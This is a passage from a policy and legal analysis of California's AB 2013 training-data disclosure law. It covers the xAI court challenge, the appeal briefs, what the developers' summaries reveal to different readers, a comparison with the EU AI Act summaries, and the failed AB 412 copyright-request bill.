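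At the first step of *Central Hudson*, California's interest is giving consumers information to help them choose between AI models. xAI contends that consumers care how a model performs, and that test results like those in its model cards serve them better than facts about training data. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary.

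He left the other steps open. Evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value for important decisions, in which case the law would not directly advance the state's interest. It might also show that the law demands more than consumers need. He also noted that "consumer curiosity" alone generally does not count as a substantial interest.

Bernal concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, but not a likelihood. Headlines tended to omit this distinction. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Justice called the order a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), and The Volokh Conspiracy stated in its title that the law likely does not violate the First Amendment. Bernal held only that xAI had not shown, on a thin record, that the law likely does. With more evidence,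 Bernal could apply the same test and rule for xAI. The vague summaries already posted might help xAI then, because a summary that states only what the data "may include" is weak evidence that the law informs anyone.

### Vagueness

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give fair notice of what it requires. xAI argues that AB 2013 fails to do so because it leaves "dataset" and "high-level summary" undefined, so a developer cannot tell whether to write 100 words or 100 pages. xAI adds that the list of twelve items is open-ended, so even a developer that addressed all of them could not be sure it had complied.

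Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that people in the industry find it ambiguous. He considered the twelve items precise enough to give "high-level summary" a meaning. He added that an incomplete list is probably sufficient, since Ninth Circuit precedent had upheld legal criteria with no list of factors.

The order leaves two practical questions unanswered. xAI also raised the mismatch between data used to "train" a system and data used in its "development", and Bernal said he would need evidence on legislative intent and industry usage to resolve it. He also declined to decide how the law treats licensed systems, or systems that one company builds and another optimizes, because xAI had not alleged that it had any. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how the law applies to a retailer that fine-tunes another company's model.

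xAI may have a procedural complaint about how its vagueness claim was handled. Bernal treated the challenge as limited to the law's application to xAI, but xAI argues in its motion that AB 2013 is vague "both facially and as applied", meaning in general as well as in xAI's case.

### The arguments on appeal

In its opening brief, xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). It argued that a training-data summary does not propose a sale, and that a company with no economic motive to publish one is not engaging in commercial speech. California responded in July that facts that help people choose between models are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, 2026, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*).

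The most detailed reply to xAI is a friend-of-the-court brief, a filing by outsiders with an interest in the result. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed it on 22 July with 18 other organizations and nine scholars, according to the group's article in Tech Policy Press, *What data was your AI trained on?*. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) points out that xAI quoted the Supreme Court as having "defined" commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, when the Court had written "usually defined".

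In reply to the argument about motive, the coalition says that drug makers don't want to publish side effects either, and that courts still treat such disclosures as commercial speech. This seems right. Disclosure laws mostly make companies publish what they would rather not, so almost none would survive if reluctance were enough to defeat them. The coalition also notes that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the data were trade secrets. Ingredient labels are a standard example of a permissible disclosure.

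The coalition asks the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer* instead of *Central Hudson*. It relies on a 2019 decision about cell phone warnings in Berkeley, in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception. That precedent makes the argument strong in this court and makes Bernal's choice of the stricter test look cautious. But the Supreme Court could change the rule, and an application to put the *Stolfi* decision on hold was pending there when the coalition filed.

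The coalition responds to Bernal's doubts about "consumer curiosity" by listing people with more at stake. A financial adviser may need to know whether a tool learned from confidential market information, and a hospital has duties under health-privacy law. The coalition also cites public health, child safety and privacy as state interests. These needs are real, but the vaguer summaries posted so far would meet few of them.

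The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports California, although free-speech groups often oppose laws that compel speech. Its summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for a relaxed test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products, and stresses that people need this information "as both consumers and citizens". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which filed with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, focuses on ownership. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others. xAI can answer that courts have held that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, but this protects the combination and not necessarily the fact that it includes copyrighted works.

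### What a ruling could change

The Ninth Circuit's narrowest option would be to affirm because xAI presented too little evidence. AB 2013 would stay in force, and xAI could gather more evidence and try again before Bernal. The judges could also affirm under *Zauderer*, since an appeals court need not adopt the lower court's reasoning. That would make factual disclosure laws much easier to defend. Endorsing *Central Hudson* would also leave AB 2013 in force but, as Transformer notes, would give companies a stronger basis for challenging other laws in court.

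A reversal on trade secrets or vagueness could stop enforcement against xAI without threatening most other statutes. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, lets them redact trade secrets. AB 2013 has no such provision, but the Legislature could add one and could also define "dataset". Other developers would probably still have to comply in the meantime. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts have generally been able to protect only the parties before them, although xAI's motion asks for statewide relief. An injunction against Bonta also would not bind private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law, though xAI could raise the same constitutional defense against them.

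A reversal under strict scrutiny would have the widest effect. If a count of tokens is not commercial speech, a developer's account of its safety testing is unlikely to be. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require companies to describe and assess risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that laws that require judgments are harder to defend than laws that require facts. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, partly because it required them to give opinions about harmful content.

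A Ninth Circuit precedent would bind federal courts in nine western states, but courts hearing challenges to the RAISE Act or to SB 315, an Illinois transparency law, could decline to follow it. Transformer's title, that the lawsuit could kill all AI transparency laws, therefore overstates the immediate effect. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the LASST brief supporting California, also told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low".

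## What the summaries allow readers to find out

Judge Bernal left open whether high-level summaries help anyone make an important decision. The answer depends on what the reader wants to know. Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by how much information they give outsiders, then identify the least disclosure that could serve each purpose of a transparency law.

| Form of disclosure | What the outsider receives | Example for a novel |
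|---|---|---|
| Description | Facts about the data, such as its size, sources and processing | The data include published books |
| Membership access | A yes or no on whether a particular document is in the data | This novel is in the data |
| Subset access | Samples or portions of the data | A few thousand random passages, perhaps one from the novel |
| Full access | Everything the developer used for training, validation and testing | The text itself, alongside everything else |

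AB 2013 requires developers only to describe their training data. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for cases where a law requires less information than a given purpose needs. They call it an "enforcement gap" when nobody makes companies publish what the law requires or checks that it is accurate, and an "impact gap" when even accurate information changes neither what the public understands nor what developers do.

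Their paper is an argument with a case study of AB 2013, not a measurement of the law's effects. They wrote it as the first summaries appeared and did not test whether readers understood them or whether developers changed their data. Measuring the law's effects would require comparable scores from before and after it took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), offers a baseline. For the December 2025 edition, Anthropic declined to disclose the size of its data, its main public datasets or its main licensed sources, calling them proprietary, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

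### A consumer comparing two chatbots

Shen and colleagues think a description is enough for someone who wants an AI product that does not use personal data, because a clear yes or no would answer their question. The summaries seldom give one. A consumer choosing between ChatGPT and Claude would read that OpenAI's data "may include" personal information and that Anthropic's contains it "incidentally". She should probably take both as a yes, which gives her no reason to prefer either. If she wanted help with medical questions, she would find no medical source named in OpenAI's summary.

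Some smaller companies give customers information they can act on. Recraft, for instance, has different training rules for individual and team accounts, which could affect which account a designer buys.

Clearer answers from the large developers might still change little. Most of them train on as much of the internet as they can, so a consumer who objects to that practice may find no good chatbot from a developer that avoids it. Few people would read longer documents. Shen and colleagues point to US home loans, where borrowers face some 50 disclosure forms and predatory lending continues. They suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. Johnston played this role when he compared the first summaries, although he could not check the companies' answers against their data.

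### A novelist looking for her book

A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book needs membership access, the ability to check whether a particular work is in the training data. She can learn from a California summary only whether the datasets contain anything under copyright. Copyright begins when an author creates a work, so almost any large collection of web text includes protected material, and even a plain yes would not show whether her book was included.

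A lawsuit is the only way for a copyright owner to find out whether a developer used a specific work, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Many artists cannot afford to sue. The committee describes a little-known artist who sees an AI-generated image that resembles her work. She needs evidence that the company copied or had access to her work, but must sue to learn whether the resemblance is a coincidence.

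A novelist checking whether a company trained on her book also needs to know where the company got its copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and it never used some of its books for training. Checking whether a book was in the training data would miss those. Item 6 of AB 2013, which asks whether the developer bought or licensed its datasets, would not reveal piracy either, because a developer that used free public web pages could also answer "no".

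### A person asking about their own data

Someone who wants to know whether a dataset contains her name, photographs or old forum posts also needs membership access, a way to check whether a particular item is in the dataset. From item 7 she can learn only whether the datasets contain anyone's personal information. She can ask a chatbot about herself, but the developer may still have used her data even if the chatbot produces none of it.

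OpenAI's summary does point her to two practical options. She can opt out of letting the company train on her content, and she can use its Privacy Portal to request removal of certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, though this does not remove it from the training data. AB 2013 does not require developers to mention either option.

Another California law, SB 923, may help more. Consumers could already have a business delete personal information it had collected directly from them. SB 923, passed in 2026, extends that right to personal information the business has collected about them, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. That could include text from other people's websites, unless the privacy law's exception for public information applies. It is unclear how a deletion request would affect a model already trained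 on the data. Shen and colleagues warn that current methods for making a model "unlearn" something do not guarantee that its output will change.

### A researcher checking for bias or test questions

A California summary includes neither the whole dataset nor a large random sample of it, and a researcher needs one or the other to judge whether training data represent different groups of people fairly.

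Even full access to the training data might not show a reader whether the model treats people fairly. A model trained on representative data can still be unfair, and a developer can train a fair model on unrepresentative data by giving extra weight to scarce examples. A reader may therefore learn more about bias by testing the model than by reading about its data.

But a high test score may reflect memorization more than ability if the test's questions and answers were in the model's training data. To check for a particular test, the researcher needs membership access. Without it, a description of how the developer removed test questions would give her some assurance, and it could easily fit in a high-level summary. AB 2013 doesn't specifically require this description, and a developer can answer item 9, on cleaning, without mentioning test questions.

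This gap also weakens xAI's argument in court that test results are more useful to consumers than facts about training data. A buyer can rely on those results only if the developer kept the test questions out of training.

### Why outsiders can hardly check a description

A laboratory can test food against its list of ingredients, but an outsider who has only the finished model has no comparable test.

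She might ask a chatbot to continue a passage from a novel. If it fails, the developer may still have used the book, because models can retain text without reproducing it on request. If it succeeds, it may have learned the passage from a review or a fan site. Ken Liu, who co-wrote the paper, found in separate research that models can even complete passages word for word without having trained on them, by joining fragments learned elsewhere.

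Statistical tests avoid some of these problems by comparing the probability a model assigns to a document with the probabilities it assigns to documents that weren't in its training data. But a researcher must first know which document to test, so she is unlikely to discover a source she hasn't already thought of. Authors could also plant a unique string of text, known as a canary, in their work and later look for traces of it in a model. Developers may filter canaries out, and researchers are still working on versions that would survive filtering.

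Several of the twelve items cannot be checked by testing the model. Questioning a chatbot, for example, cannot establish whether its developer bought a dataset. Shen and colleagues also consider size ranges and yes-or-no answers on copyright and personal information too general to verify from the model. So far, lawsuits and a hacker have revealed more about sources missing from the summaries than tests of the models have.

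Regulators have struggled to keep even food labels accurate. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It nevertheless abandoned random checks, and it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Labeling rules can also encourage companies to over-report, because they risk little by reporting too much. After a law required labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it. A developer that writes "may include" for copyright, personal information and consumer data takes similarly little risk.

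### What OpenAI and xAI told the EU

The California summaries could be vague because AB 2013 demands little or because developers are willing to publish little. The EU AI Act offers a comparison. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training content using a European Commission template, while AB 2013 sets no common format.

The duty began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not complied. They assessed five summaries, many from open-source developers, and only Microsoft's failed. They concluded that a well-funded laboratory could do what small teams had done. That is a fair conclusion about the effort required, but developers who already share their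 data openly have fewer secrets to protect.

xAI's summary for its model Grok 4.5 followed in July. In September came OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is far more specific than the company's California summary.

| Subject | OpenAI's California summary | OpenAI's EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All its generative AI systems | GPT-6 Astra |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" across all media | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million hours of video |
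| Public datasets | "Publicly available data" | Common Crawl, and others by type |
| Web crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot |
| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled content |
| User data | Material users provide or generate | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models |

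The starting dates differ by about five years, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document. Its answer on the collection period had seemed one of the clearest in its California summary, and a reader who saw only that document would have no reason to doubt it.

The names Common Crawl and GPTBot are the most useful addition. Common Crawl publishes its collection of web pages, so the owner of a website can look for her pages there, though she can't tell whether OpenAI filtered them out before training. She can also use the name GPTBot to block that crawler in future. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may copy.

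OpenAI still withholds a great deal. It lists kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources", where the template calls for the most relevant domain names the company crawled. xAI gives almost the same list in the same order. OpenAI also names no private dataset or partner. When asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements with copyright owners, it chose "Other" instead of yes or no and explained that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public content.

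*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes the EU summary as the only routine source for copyright owners who want to know whether a developer respected their opt-outs. Without domain names, they can learn a company's stated policy but not whether the company followed it on a particular site.

The EU format also does little to help a consumer compare ChatGPT with Grok. OpenAI and xAI both chose the highest size band for text, images, audio and video, and those bands have no upper limit. The consumer would find one clear difference on copyright, because OpenAI has signed the EU code of practice that includes commitments to respect opt-outs and xAI has not. AB 2013 is more direct on some other points. The EU template has no yes-or-no question on whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and no question about when the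 developer first used its datasets.

xAI's EU summary also matters to its trade-secret claim against California. For Grok 4.5 it has now published size bands, crawling dates from January 2024 to June 2026, and the fact that it licensed text and images. It also reveals that it used social media posts and conversations with Grok, and that it screens for illegal content with keyword rules and classifiers. None of these facts can still be secret. xAI would have difficulty arguing that repeating them in California would destroy anything.

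xAI would probably reply that the two laws require different things. The EU template provides size ranges and checkboxes, while AB 2013 leaves the level of detail open. xAI's EU summary also names no dataset, domain or partner, so the company could say it withheld exactly the details that rivals would copy. This reply is persuasive only if California would insist on those details, and the law's phrase "high-level summary" suggests it would not. Bernal could not consider this point because xAI published its EU summary four months after his ruling.

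### AB 412 and the right to ask about one work

The novelist cannot learn from a California or EU summary whether a company used her book. Assembly Bill 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have let her ask. An early version required developers to document every registered copyrighted work they trained on and its owner, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

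By June 2026 the bill instead relied on requests from copyright owners, who would submit proof of identity and a work's registration number through the developer's website. The developer would have 30 days to search its training datasets for the work, including excerpts and altered copies, and send the owner a list of any matches. If the developer failed to respond, the owner could sue for $1,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever was greater. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, though Bauer-Kahan agreed to give developers 30 days' notice to correct violations before a suit.

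Only a limited group would have been able to check whether their material was in a dataset. This would not have helped a blogger who had never registered her posts, or someone looking for her personal data. It also would not have restricted training. Bauer-Kahan told a Senate committee that the bill "does not say whether or how models can be trained", according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

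The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 412. Mullin (2026), in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, objected that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works against which a developer could check its data. The bill's request system eased this problem, since a developer would search only for works that owners asked about. But a registration number does not include the work itself, and the bill did not require the owner to send a copy in a form suitable for training.

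Readers can't tell whether a developer used a particular book from a summary stating that some data "may be protected by copyright", so the industry groups' argument that AB 2013 had made the bill unnecessary is unconvincing. Their concern about proprietary information is stronger, because a single request could cover many works, and a publisher with thousands of titles could learn a good deal about a developer's collection of books.

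According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, also told a legislative panel in December 2025 that the state should not require the company to tell owners whether their works were in its data. He pointed to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, including a contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts help organizations large enough to negotiate them, but a novelist without one would still not know whether OpenAI had used her book.

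The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in committee on 13 August, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026*. That hearing was the last chance for such bills to advance before the session ended on 31 August, and the California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update* describes those that did not advance as "effectively dead". Supporters would have to introduce a new bill in the next session.
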